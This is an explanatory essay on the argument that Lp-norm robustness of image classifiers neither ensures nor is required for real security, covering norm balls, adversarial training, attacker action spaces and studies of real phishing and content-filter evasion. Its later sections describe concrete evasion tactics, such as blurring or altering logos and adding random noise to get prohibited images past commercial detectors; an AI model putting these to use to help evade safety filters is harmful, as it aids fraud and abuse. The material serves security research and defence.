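# The argument that Lp robustness is neither necessary nor sufficient for real security

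## Norm balls and the argument against them

A classifier has norm robustness, often called Lp robustness, at a given input if its prediction stays the same under every change to that input up to a fixed size. Most research on defending image classifiers uses this property to measure success. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argued in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that this measure has little to do with security, because real attackers don't have to keep their changes small. Two months later, Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) proposed a contest with no limit on the size of changes in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*.

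A classifier is a program that gives each input one label from a fixed list. It receives an image as a list of numbers. MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits used heavily in this research, has images of 28 by 28 pixels, so each one is a list of 784 numbers between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and the classifier has to return the right digit. CIFAR-10, another standard collection, has colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten categories such as cats, ships and trucks. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so each image is a list of 3,072 numbers. The classifier is nearly always a neural network, a function with many adjustable coefficients. Engineers train it by adjusting the coefficients until it gives the right labels on a large set of labelled images. Its clean accuracy is the share of images kept out of training that it labels correctly.

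An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has designed to make the model err. Nothing in this definition, which Gilmer and colleagues adopt, mentions small changes. The interest in small changes goes back to Christian Szegedy and others (Ian Goodfellow was one of them), who took images that a leading network classified correctly, altered the pixels so slightly that a person would typically notice nothing, and got a different label. Many later papers built the smallness into the definition. In the version that Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, write down, an image $\hat{x}$ counts as an adversarial example for a classifier $F$ if there is an ordinary image $x$ of class $c_x$ such that

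$$F(x) = c_x, \qquad F(\hat{x}) \neq c_x, \qquad D(x, \hat{x}) \leq \varepsilon .$$

An altered image counts as an adversarial example if the model classifies the original correctly, misclassifies the altered version, and the distance $D$ between the two is at most some budget $\varepsilon$. Critics of norm balls dispute the third condition.

### Measuring a change

For $D$, researchers almost always take an Lp norm of the change $\delta = \hat{x} - x$. For an image with $d$ numbers the formula is

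$$\|\delta\|_p = \Big( \sum_{i=1}^{d} |\delta_i|^p \Big)^{1/p} .$$

The L1 distance between two images is the sum of the absolute pixel changes, and the L2 distance is the ordinary Euclidean length of the change. As $p$ grows, the largest single change comes to dominate the sum, and in the limit, L-infinity, only that change counts. L0 is the number of pixels changed, regardless of how much each one changes. It is not technically a norm, since doubling the size of a change leaves the count the same, but the literature treats it as one. The norm ball around an image is the set of all images within distance $\varepsilon$ of it. Under L-infinity the ball is a cube, because each pixel can move up or down by up to $\varepsilon$ independently of the others.

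These measures can behave oddly. For example, anybody would read a black 28 by 28 image with one white vertical stroke, 2 pixels wide and 20 tall, as a 1. Shifting the stroke one pixel to the right turns the 20 pixels along its left edge black and the 20 pixels just beyond its right edge white, so 40 pixels change, each by the full range of 1. By comparison, a grey haze over the original image might lighten every black pixel by 0.3 and darken every white one by 0.3.

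| Measure | Stroke shifted by one pixel | Haze of 0.3 over the whole image |
|---|---|---|
| L0 (pixels changed) | 40 | 784 |
| L1 (sum of absolute changes) | 40 | 235.2 |
| L2 (Euclidean length) | √40 ≈ 6.3 | 8.4 |
| L-infinity (largest change) | 1 | 0.3 |

The usual budget on MNIST is 0.3 in L-infinity, which puts the haze inside the ball and the shifted stroke far outside it. Yet the shift is the smaller change on the other three measures and leaves the digit just as legible. Raising the budget does not fix this, because including the shift would require $\varepsilon = 1$, and a ball of radius 1 contains every possible image. Even at 0.5, the ball around every image contains the same uniform mid-grey picture, and no classifier can label that picture both a 3 and an 8.

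Gilmer and colleagues point out that shifting an image by one pixel looks subtle to a person but, for most images, is a large change in any Lp norm. Sharif and colleagues measured this kind of change in two colour photographs, a dog and a horse, which a network classified as a cat and a truck after slight shifts and rotations. In each case, at least 3,010 of the 3,072 pixel values differed between the original and the altered image, the L2 distance was at least 15.83, and the L-infinity distance was at least 0.87. The usual limits for images of this kind are 0.5 in L2 and 8/255 (about 0.03) in L-infinity, so both distances were roughly thirty times the limit.

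### The standard rules

Gilmer and colleagues went through the defence papers of the time and found the same game in nearly all of them, well over fifty. They call it the standard rules. The attacker receives an image $x$ drawn at random from the data, with true label $y$, and may add any change $\delta$ whose norm stays within $\varepsilon$. The attacker wins if the model then gives a wrong label (in some papers, one particular wrong label). Choosing a more convenient starting image is against the rules, and so is building an input from scratch. In practice the attacker's task becomes a maximisation problem:

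$$\delta_{\mathrm{adv}} = \underset{\|\delta\|_p \leq \varepsilon}{\arg\max} \; L(x + \delta, y) .$$

Here $L$ is the loss, a number that is high when the model puts little weight on the true label. The common way to attack the problem is projected gradient descent. An attacker who knows the whole network can compute, for every pixel, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss. In the L-infinity version the attacker moves all the pixels a small step in the harmful direction, pulls back any pixel that has strayed more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value, and repeats this some tens or hundreds of times. Researchers then score the model by its error rate on the results,

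$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \big[ \mathbb{1}\big( f(x + \delta_{\mathrm{adv}}) \neq y \big) \big] ,$$

or, which comes to the same thing, by the share that it still gets right, its robust accuracy. This is an average over images. A model with a robust accuracy of 70% has, for the other 30% of test images, either a wrong answer to begin with or a wrong answer somewhere in the ball.

An attack can fail because no harmful change exists or because the search was poor, so robust accuracy under an attack is only an upper bound on true robust accuracy. The exact figure is infeasible to compute for networks of useful size. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) note in *RobustBench* that computing it for Lp balls is NP-hard even for single-layer networks. Gilmer and colleagues counted 18 published defences whose claims had been overturned by stronger attacks by mid-2018.

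One defence that has held up is adversarial training. At each step of training, the engineers run an attack on the current images and then adjust the network's coefficients $\theta$ to get the attacked versions right, so that the whole procedure approximates

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_p \leq \varepsilon} L_{\theta}(x + \delta, y) \Big] .$$

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem described above, so adversarial training optimises the test score more or less directly. This is an effective way to raise the score, but it gives no particular reason to expect the model to behave well on input changes that the inner maximum leaves out.

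Certification gives a lower bound on true robustness by proving that the ball contains no harmful change. One method works through the network layer by layer, computing lower and upper limits for every intermediate value across all inputs in the ball. If the final lower limit for the right label's score is above the upper limits for all the other labels, no change in the ball can alter the prediction. Other methods add random noise to the input many times, take a vote among the resulting labels, and derive a guarantee that holds with a stated probability. Such proofs tend to understate robustness, often badly, when the network was not trained for them.

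Croce and colleagues maintain RobustBench, a public leaderboard that scores models by these rules. Their standard test, AutoAttack, runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images the model still classifies correctly after the one before. They exclude some kinds of model, such as randomised ones, arguing that these often make attacks harder to run without being much more robust. On 2 April 2026, the top CIFAR-10 entry for an L-infinity budget of 8/255 had a clean accuracy of 93.68% and a robust accuracy of 73.71%, compared with 94.78% and 0.0% for an ordinary network without any defence. The adversarially trained model that Aleksander Madry and colleagues presented in 2018, about the time of the critique, scores 87.14% and 44.04%, so progress on this measure has been considerable. The top entry is well above average, though. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) calculated a mean clean accuracy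 of 87.49% and a mean robust accuracy of 53.44% across 98 defended models from the leaderboard.

The second-placed model kept 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, which would have put it first, but a more specialised attack lowered that to 73.10%. Much further down the ranking, a small network with a certificate classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly, but its robust accuracy is provably at least 32.24%. The strongest known attack leaves it at 32.64%, so the true value lies within a range of 0.4 percentage points.

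### The argument

None of this machinery is in dispute. What Gilmer and colleagues questioned was the step from a high robust accuracy to a claim about security. They argued mostly from cases, such as altered road signs and pirated video streams. Set out as numbered premises, the argument runs:

1. Attackers have other options. Somebody who wants to get past a real classifier can usually submit inputs far outside the norm ball (Gilmer and colleagues distinguish five action spaces, the widest of which is any input at all).
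2. Security does not require norm robustness. A system can hold off the attackers it actually faces although its classifier errs somewhere inside the ball.
3. Norm robustness is not enough for security. A model can keep its prediction constant throughout the ball and still fail on inputs outside it that an attacker is free to submit.
4. Research that optimises norm robustness and claims to improve security is therefore misdirected.

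The third premise is the least controversial. Brown and colleagues point out that a defence against small modifications of all the pixels does not protect against an attacker who rotates the image slightly. Even researchers who build norm-robust models accept this. Croce and colleagues describe robustness to small Lp changes as "a necessary but not sufficient notion of robustness", and cite the critique.

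That phrase also shows where the two sides disagree, because Croce and colleagues call Lp robustness "necessary" and the second premise denies that it is. In support of that denial, Gilmer and colleagues report that they looked for a real product or service whose attackers would have to make changes that nobody can distinguish from the original, and found no compelling case. They also point out that the classifier is only one part of a system. For example, the designers of a voice assistant can have it notify its owner of every command it receives, which makes a hidden command less effective even if the speech model accepts it. The second argument seems stronger.

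The second consideration is stronger, because the first shows only that attackers don't need small changes. An attacker who can submit anything can also submit a slightly altered image, so small changes may still be useful.

The fourth premise does not follow from the second and third alone. A seat belt is neither necessary nor sufficient for surviving a crash, but engineers still have good reason to improve seat belts. The argument also needs the empirical claim that gains inside the ball have mostly failed to carry over to other threat models. Whether norm robustness is necessary, whether it is sufficient, and whether studying it is a mistake are therefore separate questions, and evidence on one does not settle the others.

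Gilmer and colleagues also limit their conclusion. They exempt work that studies small changes for reasons other than security, such as better generalisation, and older research on spam filters that used real attacks to justify its limits on the attacker. They ask everyone else either to state a realistic threat model or to justify the standard rules, probably on grounds other than security. They would want researchers to study any realistic application for Lp robustness that turned up.

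The critique is interesting partly because Goodfellow co-wrote both 2018 papers, having earlier helped establish the error rate within a norm ball as a metric with Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy. He had intended it as a toy problem. He disagreed with his co-authors on some points, and the first paper records his separate views on test error and on the value of studying small changes as basic research.

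Sharif and colleagues reached a similar-sounding conclusion about human perception in the same year. In online studies with 399 participants, they found that people often gave different labels to images that were close in Lp norm, and concluded that such closeness is neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike. The security argument does not depend on this result, because Gilmer and colleagues hold that the standard rules would lack a strong security motivation even if Lp norms matched human perception perfectly.

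## What a real attacker is free to submit

How far an attacker can stray from an ordinary input depends on the attacker's goal. A pirate who streams a boxing match to people who haven't paid for it has to keep the match watchable, while a thief trying to unlock a stolen phone has no content to preserve. Gilmer and colleagues sorted such goals into five action spaces. An action space is the set of inputs that an attacker can submit and still achieve the goal. It is one part of a threat model, which states the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities.

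Gilmer and colleagues describe the spaces in words. To write them as sets, let $\mathcal{X}$ be all possible inputs, $x$ a starting input that the attacker did not choose, $x'$ the input that the attacker submits, and $k$ some content that the attacker wants to deliver, such as an advertisement. Then the spaces are

$$
\begin{aligned}
A_{\mathrm{ind}}(x) &= \{x' : \text{no person can tell } x' \text{ from } x\} \\
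A_{\mathrm{pres}}(x) &= \{x' : x' \text{ clearly still shows or does what } x \text{ does}\} \\
A_{\mathrm{norm}} &= \{x' : \text{a person would take } x' \text{ for a real input}\} \\
A_{\mathrm{cont}}(k) &= \{x' : x' \text{ carries the content } k\} \\
A_{\mathrm{any}} &= \mathcal{X}
\end{aligned}
$$

| Action space | Starting point | What has to survive | Who could spoil the attack by noticing |
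|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change, $A_{\mathrm{ind}}(x)$ | Given to the attacker | Everything a person can perceive | Anyone able to compare the input with the original |
| Content-preserving change, $A_{\mathrm{pres}}(x)$ | Given to the attacker | The particular content, such as this boxing match | Often nobody, since viewers may be on the attacker's side |
| Non-suspicious input, $A_{\mathrm{norm}}$ | Attacker's choice, or none | A normal appearance | A bystander or a guard |
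| Content-constrained input, $A_{\mathrm{cont}}(k)$ | Attacker's choice, or none | Some payload, such as an advertisement or working malware | Depends on the payload |
| Unconstrained input, $A_{\mathrm{any}}$ | Attacker's choice, or none | Nothing | Nobody |

### The spaces in practice

An attacker limited to indistinguishable changes receives a random input and may alter it only in ways that a person cannot detect. Which changes qualify depends on the person, since someone who glances at an image for a second misses differences that a motivated examiner with plenty of time would find. Gilmer and colleagues therefore allow for a softer version with a probability of detection. Some attacks benefit from being harder to spot even if a person could still detect them.

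Their main example of a content-preserving change is a pirated stream of a boxing match. A video platform runs a program that compares each stream with the copyrighted original, and the pirate alters the picture until the program no longer detects the copy. Viewers want to see this particular fight, so the pirate cannot substitute a video that is easier to disguise. But the viewers collaborate with the pirate by putting up with odd cropping or a large border. Real pirates crop the picture or film a television screen, and some have hidden whole films inside 360-degree videos.

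Somebody who posts a compromising image of a particular person to harass them is under the same limit, because the victim has to remain recognisable. But here the people who come across the image neither help the attacker nor set out to stop the attack, though some of them may report the post if the platform lets them. *An Adversarial Adversarial Paper Review Review* points out that the result only has to be recognisable to a human as the original, so the attacker can scale it, rotate it or add random boxes.

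An attacker who only needs an input to avoid suspicion doesn't have to start from an existing one. Suppose the attacker wants a voice assistant to unlock a house or buy something, and hides the command in a voicemail or a television advertisement. How the recording sounds matters only if somebody is in the room and the device doesn't read the command back aloud. If nobody is home, the attacker could play any noise, and an attacker who doesn't mind a spoken confirmation probably doesn't mind a strange sound either. Nicholas Carlini and others had already shown that a command can be hidden in a burst of noise that people cannot understand but the device can, or in a clean recording altered so little that the result is 99% similar to the original. Which of the two would arouse less suspicion depends on the room. The attacker could also compose a harmless-sounding recording from scratch.

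The face blacklist is a similar case. Cameras at a building's entrance compare every visitor with stored photographs of a group of banned people. Guards there don't know the banned faces, but they check that each visitor's face is visible and watch for odd behaviour. The group succeeds if any one member gets inside, in any disguise that looks like a real and mostly uncovered face. The guards never see the undisguised face, so they don't care how far the disguise departs from it. If the building sends the guards home, the attackers no longer need to look normal and the attack becomes unconstrained, even though the classifier hasn't changed.

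An attacker with a content constraint may submit anything that carries the payload. Image spammers put their advertisement into a picture to get it past a text filter, and they design that picture from scratch. Someone trying to cause trouble by getting any objectionable material onto a social network has the same freedom. For malware, the payload is a function, and human perception may not matter at all. The author of a malicious program can rewrite all of its code as long as it still performs that function, and sophisticated authors already encrypt the payload and randomise the routine that decrypts it.

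Some defence papers model a malware author as someone who takes a random malicious program from the training data and alters a few of the features the defender measures. Gilmer and colleagues find this implausible, since malware authors care about those features only when doing so helps them. They add that a malware detector that makes mistakes may still be useful if the features it uses are hard to change, or if the people it screens out have little incentive to try hard.

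The thief with the stolen phone has the greatest freedom. The phone unlocks when it recognises the owner's face in a depth image and an intensity image, and the thief can hold anything in front of the sensors with nobody watching. The object has to exist physically, which rules out many arrays of numbers that a researcher could feed straight into a model. Gilmer and colleagues treat this requirement as a separate restriction that can accompany any of the action spaces. The thief can therefore submit any input in $\mathcal{X}$ that a physical object can produce at the sensors.

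### Which sets contain which

The table looks like a ladder from the tightest limit to none, but only some of the rungs are in line. Anyone who cannot tell two images apart sees the same content in both, so $A_{\mathrm{ind}}(x) \subseteq A_{\mathrm{pres}}(x)$. If the starting input carries the content $k$, then anything that preserves all its content carries $k$ as well, so $A_{\mathrm{pres}}(x) \subseteq A_{\mathrm{cont}}(k)$. Letting the attacker choose among all such starting inputs gives the whole content-constrained set:

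$$A_{\mathrm{cont}}(k) = \bigcup_{x \text{ carries } k} A_{\mathrm{pres}}(x) .$$

The union contains every input that carries $k$, because each one preserves its own content and can serve as its own starting point. A spammer who has to deliver one particular message and a spammer who will settle for any advertisement therefore differ only in their choice of starting point. Marco Barreno and others drew that distinction in earlier work on spam filters.

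The requirement that an input look normal does not fit this sequence. A boxing match filmed off a television screen preserves its content but does not look like a normal broadcast. An ordinary holiday photograph looks normal but contains neither the boxing match nor an advertisement. So $A_{\mathrm{norm}}$ neither contains nor is contained in either $A_{\mathrm{pres}}(x)$ or $A_{\mathrm{cont}}(k)$. Even an input indistinguishable from the original is non-suspicious only if the original was.

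Attackers can also face both requirements at once. A fraudulent email has to carry a link to the fraudster's site and pass for a message from the recipient's bank, so it belongs to $A_{\mathrm{cont}}(k) \cap A_{\mathrm{norm}}$. This combination has no separate name among the five categories.

A guarantee against errors throughout $A_{\mathrm{pres}}(x)$ would also cover indistinguishable changes, but a guarantee for indistinguishable changes alone would not cover all of $A_{\mathrm{pres}}(x)$. A classifier that handled every normal-looking input correctly might still not stop the pirate, who is free to submit strange ones.

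The norm ball fits none of these categories well. A very small ball lies inside $A_{\mathrm{ind}}(x)$ but excludes subtle changes that are large in Lp norm, such as the one-pixel shift. A larger ball still excludes many of them and also includes plainly visible changes. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that the standard rules come closest to the indistinguishable case, and they attribute the poor fit to weak motivation for the rules, not to a gap in the taxonomy.

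### Goals, knowledge and turns

Most of the taxonomy's other axes affect what an attacker can find or what counts as success, rather than the set of permitted inputs. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted one needs a particular wrong label. This distinction can indirectly change the set of permitted inputs. At a checkpoint that admits only people on a list, an attacker has to match somebody on that list, and a guard may compare the visitor with the photograph the system brings up. Sharif and others had shown that specially made glasses could cause a face recogniser to make such a match. Gilmer and colleagues reply that an attacker with a choice would prefer a good prosthetic disguise, which also fools the guard.

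An attacker's access to the model affects how easily they can find an input that works, but it doesn't change which inputs would work. A white-box attacker knows the model's parameters. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see the answers, and the defender may limit the number of attempts. For example, a social network that bans people after their first prohibited upload gives them little opportunity to find an input that works.

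The order of play can shrink the attacker's action space considerably. If the attacker has to settle on a procedure before the defender builds the model, that procedure produces a fixed distribution of inputs. The defender can collect samples and train on them, and what the attacker might have done instead no longer matters. If the defender has to commit first, the attacker can search the whole action space for weaknesses in the finished model. Gilmer and colleagues complain that many papers on detecting adversarial examples left the order of play unclear. Carlini and David Wagner then broke many of the detectors with attacks adapted to them. In repeated games, such as the one between spammers and filters, both sides keep revising, and a filter that stops this month's attacks can be worth having even though it will need an update.

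### Whether any attacker has to be indistinguishable

Gilmer and colleagues had realistic examples for four of the five spaces, but they searched for a system whose attackers need indistinguishable changes and found no compelling case. This doesn't prove that none exists, and they call their own scenarios sketches that do not reflect a complete understanding of each system. They argue that anyone who wants to study a set of rules for the sake of security bears the burden of proof and should supply at least one good example.

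An attacker must make the submitted input indistinguishable from the original only if a person can compare the two, that person would stop the attack on noticing any difference, and the attacker has no other way to reach the goal, such as a different starting point. These conditions are hard to meet together. The boxing audience doesn't care about differences, and the platform gives its copy of the original to the matching program that the pirate wants to fool. A listener who hears a doctored advertisement has probably never heard the clean version.

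Two scenarios from the literature come a little closer. In one, a driver alters a number plate so that a traffic camera misreads it. The driver has some reason to keep the plate looking like the real one, in case the police stop the car for something else. But the plate only has to show the officer the right number and not look odd, so it can have plenty of visible wear and dirt. Gilmer and colleagues add that people can review the camera's pictures, and that anyone wrongly ticketed can challenge the ticket in court. The driver would do better with something that also defeats a human reader, such as simulated mud or a clear spray meant to overexpose the photograph.

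The other scenario is a cheque that a cash machine reads as a larger amount than the one written on it. A subtle change works against the attacker here, because a bank teller who looks at the stored picture will see the true amount and reverse the transaction. A conventional forgery, which shows the larger amount to both people and machines, is more likely to pass that review. The same reasoning applies wherever a person later reviews the classifier's decisions, since a reviewer who can't see the change will reach the correct answer.

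Stealth still has value. A less noticeable attack may run for longer, and an attacker who gets caught may be able to deny it. Suppose a conspicuous attack has a 50% chance of discovery each day and a subtle one has a 1% chance. The conspicuous attack lasts 2 days on average and the subtle one 100, so if both earn the same amount per day, the subtle one earns fifty times as much on average. A defence that eliminated only the subtle attack would seriously hurt the attacker, who would still have the conspicuous one and might be able to repeat it with a new account.

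The finding is well supported as a claim about hard limits on attackers. It is less convincing as a reason to dismiss small changes altogether, because an attacker can strongly prefer them without needing them. Modeling that preference would mean estimating how much each visible change reduces the attacker's gain. The standard rules don't do this, since they allow every change inside the Lp ball without penalty and forbid every change outside it.

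### Tramèr's questions

Advertisers have more reason to keep their changes small. *AdVersarial* (Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues, 2018) studied perceptual ad blockers, which recognise advertisements by their appearance. An advertiser wants to get past the blocker but also wants readers to see an attractive advertisement, so large, obvious changes cost money. The accompanying slides describe a second attack, in which a user called Jerry uploads content that makes the blocker hide a post by another user, Tom.

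Florian Tramèr's slides also set out questions for deciding whether adversarial examples are a serious concern for a given system. They use the term in the narrow sense, for inputs with small changes:

- Is there an adversary?
- Are there no simpler attacks? An attacker might be able to use unaltered inputs that the model already gets wrong, or inputs that deceive people as well.
- Does the attacker have white-box access to the model, or failing that, can the attacker query it or obtain its training data?

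According to the slides, "adversarial examples are likely not the most relevant threat" unless every answer is yes. The doctored cheque has an adversary but fails the question about simpler attacks, because ordinary forgery exists. The altered stop sign, the most common motivating example in the literature, fails the same question because anybody can knock a sign over.

Ad blocking is a much better example of a setting where an attacker might use small changes. Advertisers lose money to blockers, so they have a real motive to evade them. If a blocker runs in the reader's browser, the advertiser can also install a copy and study it at leisure. It is harder to say whether a simpler attack would be enough. An advertiser could try several ordinary designs and keep one that the blocker misses, which might be easy or hard depending on the blocker's error rate. Deceiving people as well would mean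 passing off an advertisement as ordinary content, but many countries require advertisers to label their advertisements. Small changes therefore look like a sensible option.

Even so, ad blocking isn't quite the example that Gilmer and colleagues were looking for. Readers have no unaltered copy to compare with, and the advertiser designs the image and can redesign it. A new background colour might work as well as an invisible change. The advertiser's action space is content-constrained, with a strong commercial preference for designs that look good. The answer to all of Tramèr's questions can therefore be yes even when the attack doesn't have to be indistinguishable, because the questions are about which attack is most likely, not which attacks are possible. Somebody deciding where to spend money on defence may find it more useful to know the most likely attack. The questions help less with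 choosing the size of the norm ball or deciding whether to use one.

### No test for preserved content

The taxonomy's main weakness is that its sets have no usable definition. A single line of code can check whether an image lies in a norm ball, but Gilmer and colleagues acknowledge that no obvious function decides whether a change has preserved the content or has gone so far that a person would no longer recognise the original.

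The norm ball is appealing partly because it avoids this problem. If the ball is small enough, every image in it has the same correct label as the image at the centre, so researchers can score a model on a huge number of new images without anyone labelling them. Gilmer and colleagues call this label propagation. It covers only a tiny fraction of all possible images, and they concede that evaluating a model automatically on the rest is hard.

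One blogger, replying to Gilmer and colleagues, tried to define content-preserving changes precisely. Inputs belong to the same group if an observer who knows the task regards them as equivalent for that task, and a change preserves content if it leaves the input in the same group. But constructing the groups may be no easier than working out how the observer does the task, in which case specifying the right set of changes is as hard as learning the right model.

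A program that could reliably decide whether two images show the same digit, however strange either looks, would itself be a robust digit classifier. It could compare an unknown image with a clear example of each digit from 0 to 9 and pick the match. Anyone who had it would not need the classifier under test. Likewise, a program that could always tell whether an altered version of the harassing photograph still showed the same person would be a perfect face recogniser. Image similarity measures that rely on neural networks don't solve this problem, because those networks are the kind of model whose robustness is in question.

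The vagueness of $A_{\mathrm{pres}}(x)$ is a bigger problem for defenders than for critics. A researcher can show that a model fails under content-preserving changes with one altered image that the model gets wrong and a few people who agree on what the image depicts. Showing that the model withstands all such changes requires searching or reasoning about the entire set, which a computer cannot do without some rule for what belongs to it. A model that pirates have already fooled is therefore still insecure, however vague the set is. But the vagueness helps explain why researchers who wanted to measure progress kept returning to the norm ball, and why the proposed substitutes tend to replace human judgement with a fixed list of transformations or a panel of people.

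The seriousness of this difficulty depends on the content. For malware, a researcher can run the altered program in a sandbox, an isolated test machine, and check that it still does its damage. This test is only partial, since the program may behave differently on another occasion, but it doesn't require a theory of human perception. Checking whether something looks suspicious is harder to automate, although researchers can ask people. Bauer, in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, describes asking people whether eyeglasses designed to fool a face recogniser look real. Their answers would presumably differ between a busy entrance and a quiet one. Gilmer and colleagues suggest solving particular threats of this kind before attempting any general measure.

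The same blogger also objected that, at the wide end of the taxonomy, counting any input a system gets wrong as an adversarial example blurs the line between a secure model and one that simply generalises well. Gilmer and colleagues partly accept this, since they describe errors found by an adversary as "still just errors". But they also think that, in a useful threat model, neither side should have a practical strategy that always succeeds. If an attacker can submit anything, as often as necessary, and the classifier makes any mistakes at all, it is hard to see how a defence of the classifier alone could meet that condition. The phone maker can limit the number of failed scans or add another sensor, but both measures lie outside the classifier's decision rule.

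## How attackers deceive deployed classifiers

The example that defence papers most often use as motivation is a stop sign, altered so that a self-driving car misreads it. Gilmer and colleagues ask how likely somebody who wanted to cause a crash would be to choose a small adversarial change over an attack with no machine learning in it. They put the same question to other popular scenarios. In symbols, an attacker has a range of possible attacks $a$, each with a chance of success $p(a)$ and a cost $c(a)$ that covers money, effort, expertise and the risk of arrest. If success is worth $V$, the attacker's best choice is

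$$a^{*} = \underset{a}{\arg\max} \; \big[\, p(a)\,V - c(a) \,\big] .$$

Small changes to an input matter for security if they are the best choice for some realistic attacker, or would become the best choice once the defender blocked easier attacks.

### Stop signs, number plates, cheques and glasses

The altered signs that Evtimov and others tested were easy to notice, and they count as small changes only in the L0 sense, because most of each sign was left unchanged. Making one takes expertise, and it may not work on the model in the car, in different light, or from another angle. Anybody can knock a sign over, which defeats every classifier in any light, or cover it with a bag or a picture of a different sign.

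Signs also blow over in the wind, some junctions are missing signs, and shops sell T-shirts with speed limits printed on them. Designers therefore have to keep the car safe when its classifier gets a sign wrong, with or without an attacker. Gilmer and colleagues doubt that designers would want a classifier that resists invisible changes but misreads ordinary signs more often.

Stealth also has some value in an attack on a stop sign, since human drivers still stop at the altered sign and have no reason to report it. But the resulting crashes would soon draw attention to the junction.

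Much the same is true of the number plate, the cheque and the face-recognition glasses. In each case the attacker has an alternative, such as ordinary forgery or a good prosthetic mask, that also fools the people who might otherwise correct the classifier's mistake.

All of this is reasoning about what criminals would sensibly do. Some researchers have since looked at what they actually do.

### Phishing pages

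In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) studied phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords. The gradients in the title measure how each pixel affects the loss, and projected gradient descent relies on them. The team searched the logs of a commercial detector that examines screenshots with several image classifiers, including one that identifies logos and another that looks for input forms.

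The researchers restricted the search to the 40 websites that phishers imitated most often in July 2022. The detector was uncertain about 9,174 pages and referred them to human analysts. Two of the researchers looked through the screenshots for possible adversarial examples and stopped when they had 100, after about 4,600 pages. The pages they rejected were merely unlike the detector's training data, for example because a company had changed its logo.

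| What the phisher did | Pages out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Altered the company name in the logo | 25 |
| Blurred the logo | 23 |
| Cropped parts of the page | 20 |
| Left out the company name | 16 |
| Left out the logo | 13 |
| Used a different logo | 12 |
| Stretched the logo | 11 |
| Repeated forms or images | 10 |
| Added a background pattern | 8 |
| Disguised login words (such as "Passwrd") | 6 |
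| Masked parts of the page | 3 |

The counts add up to 147 because some pages combined several tricks. The most common ones stop text-recognition software from reading the company's name, and phishers have used similar tricks for decades. None of them requires computing a gradient. Many also change the image by far more than any usual norm ball allows. For example, swapping one logo for another changes some pixels by nearly their full range.

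The sample probably understates how common optimised attacks are. It contains only pages that left the detector uncertain. A page that fooled the detector completely, which is what an attacker optimising against a model aims for, would have passed as harmless and never reached an analyst. The researchers also picked their candidates by eye, which is a poor way to find imperceptible changes. But phishers could not see this detector's scores, so they would have had to optimise against a stand-in model, and some of the resulting pages would presumably have landed in the uncertain range.

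Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove how phishers made these pages. A phisher may have blurred a logo on a guess or used an algorithm to do it, and only the phisher could confirm which. They think guessing is much more likely, because the tricks take little effort and work.

Another of their case studies was a contest in August and September 2021. The organisers gave contestants ten phishing pages and seven detectors to evade. Contestants had to rewrite the HTML so that each page looked the same in a browser but every detector gave it a phishing probability below 0.1. Four teams achieved all 70 evasions, and the organisers ranked them by how many times they queried the detectors: 320, 343, 608 and 9,982.

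The winners, two scientists from Kaspersky, had planned to build their own copy of the detectors and attack the copy, an approach that takes many queries. When they saw that the leading team had needed only a few hundred, they relied on their knowledge of HTML instead. They waited to see how the others did and made their last submission on day 42, while the third-placed contestant, who worked alone, had finished on day 12. The number of queries, which researchers often use to measure an attack's difficulty, is therefore a poor measure of the human effort.

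The contest required the page to look unchanged, which is close to the purpose of the standard rules. But it didn't limit how much contestants could change the page's code. So even a strict limit on what people may notice need not limit how much the classifier's input changes.

The remaining case study describes how Facebook handles spam. Its image classifier is the last of four layers, after checks for automation, for fake or stolen accounts, and for suspicious patterns of activity. A blocked spammer usually can't tell which layer was responsible, and the automation check looks for the rapid, repeated queries that many published attacks need. The case study is an inside account of how the defences work and doesn't measure how many attackers they stop.

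Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed all 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning that the four leading security conferences published from 2019 to 2021. Of these papers, 89% considered only deep learning, and 63% ran experiments on images, compared with 5% on malware, phishing or network intrusion. One in five experimented on a real system. Apruzzese and colleagues don't fault any single paper for this, and they note that more papers were assuming an attacker with limited knowledge or a limited number of queries. But they argue that the field as a whole leaves out much of what attackers do.

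### Prohibited images

Images are a fairer test of the critique, since most work on norm balls concerns them. *Stealthy Porn* (Yuan, Tang and colleagues, 2019) studies sexual images that underground advertisers had altered to get past content filters. The sample had more than 4,000 images, according to the conference talk's listing on Class Central, a course catalogue.

The slides by Yuan and colleagues show pictures with added noise, abnormal shapes, transparent boxes and altered colours. They place these pictures between the adversarial examples of the research literature, whose noise people can hardly see, and corrupted images, which have so much noise that they are meaningless. The advertisers could accept obvious distortion, but they needed the picture to stay attractive and the promotional text to stay legible. They are real examples of the content-constrained attacker described in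 the previous section.

*Benchmarking Robustness to Adversarial Image Obfuscations* (Stimberg, Chakrabarti et al., 2023) reports that attackers manipulate images in this way daily and at scale on online platforms. The researchers, some from Google's advertising safety group, built a test from 22 drastic transformations similar to those they had seen attackers use against Google's image policy classifiers. Some cover the picture with icons or coloured patterns, and others paste it into another photograph at an angle. The researchers made each transformation as damaging as possible while leaving at most 2 of 50 sample images unrecognisable to a person. Training models against Lp changes did not help them withstand these transformations.

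Their test cannot show how rare optimised attacks are, because they deliberately left out any manipulation that requires access to the model's predictions. But they can see what attackers upload, and they too say that most real attacks are not Lp attacks.

An attacker gains little by optimising noise if random noise works. In *Adversarial Examples Versus Cloud-based Detectors* (2019), researchers got pornographic images past the commercial detectors of Microsoft, Amazon and Google by adding random noise. Detectors from Baidu and Alibaba were harder to fool with another kind of noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white.

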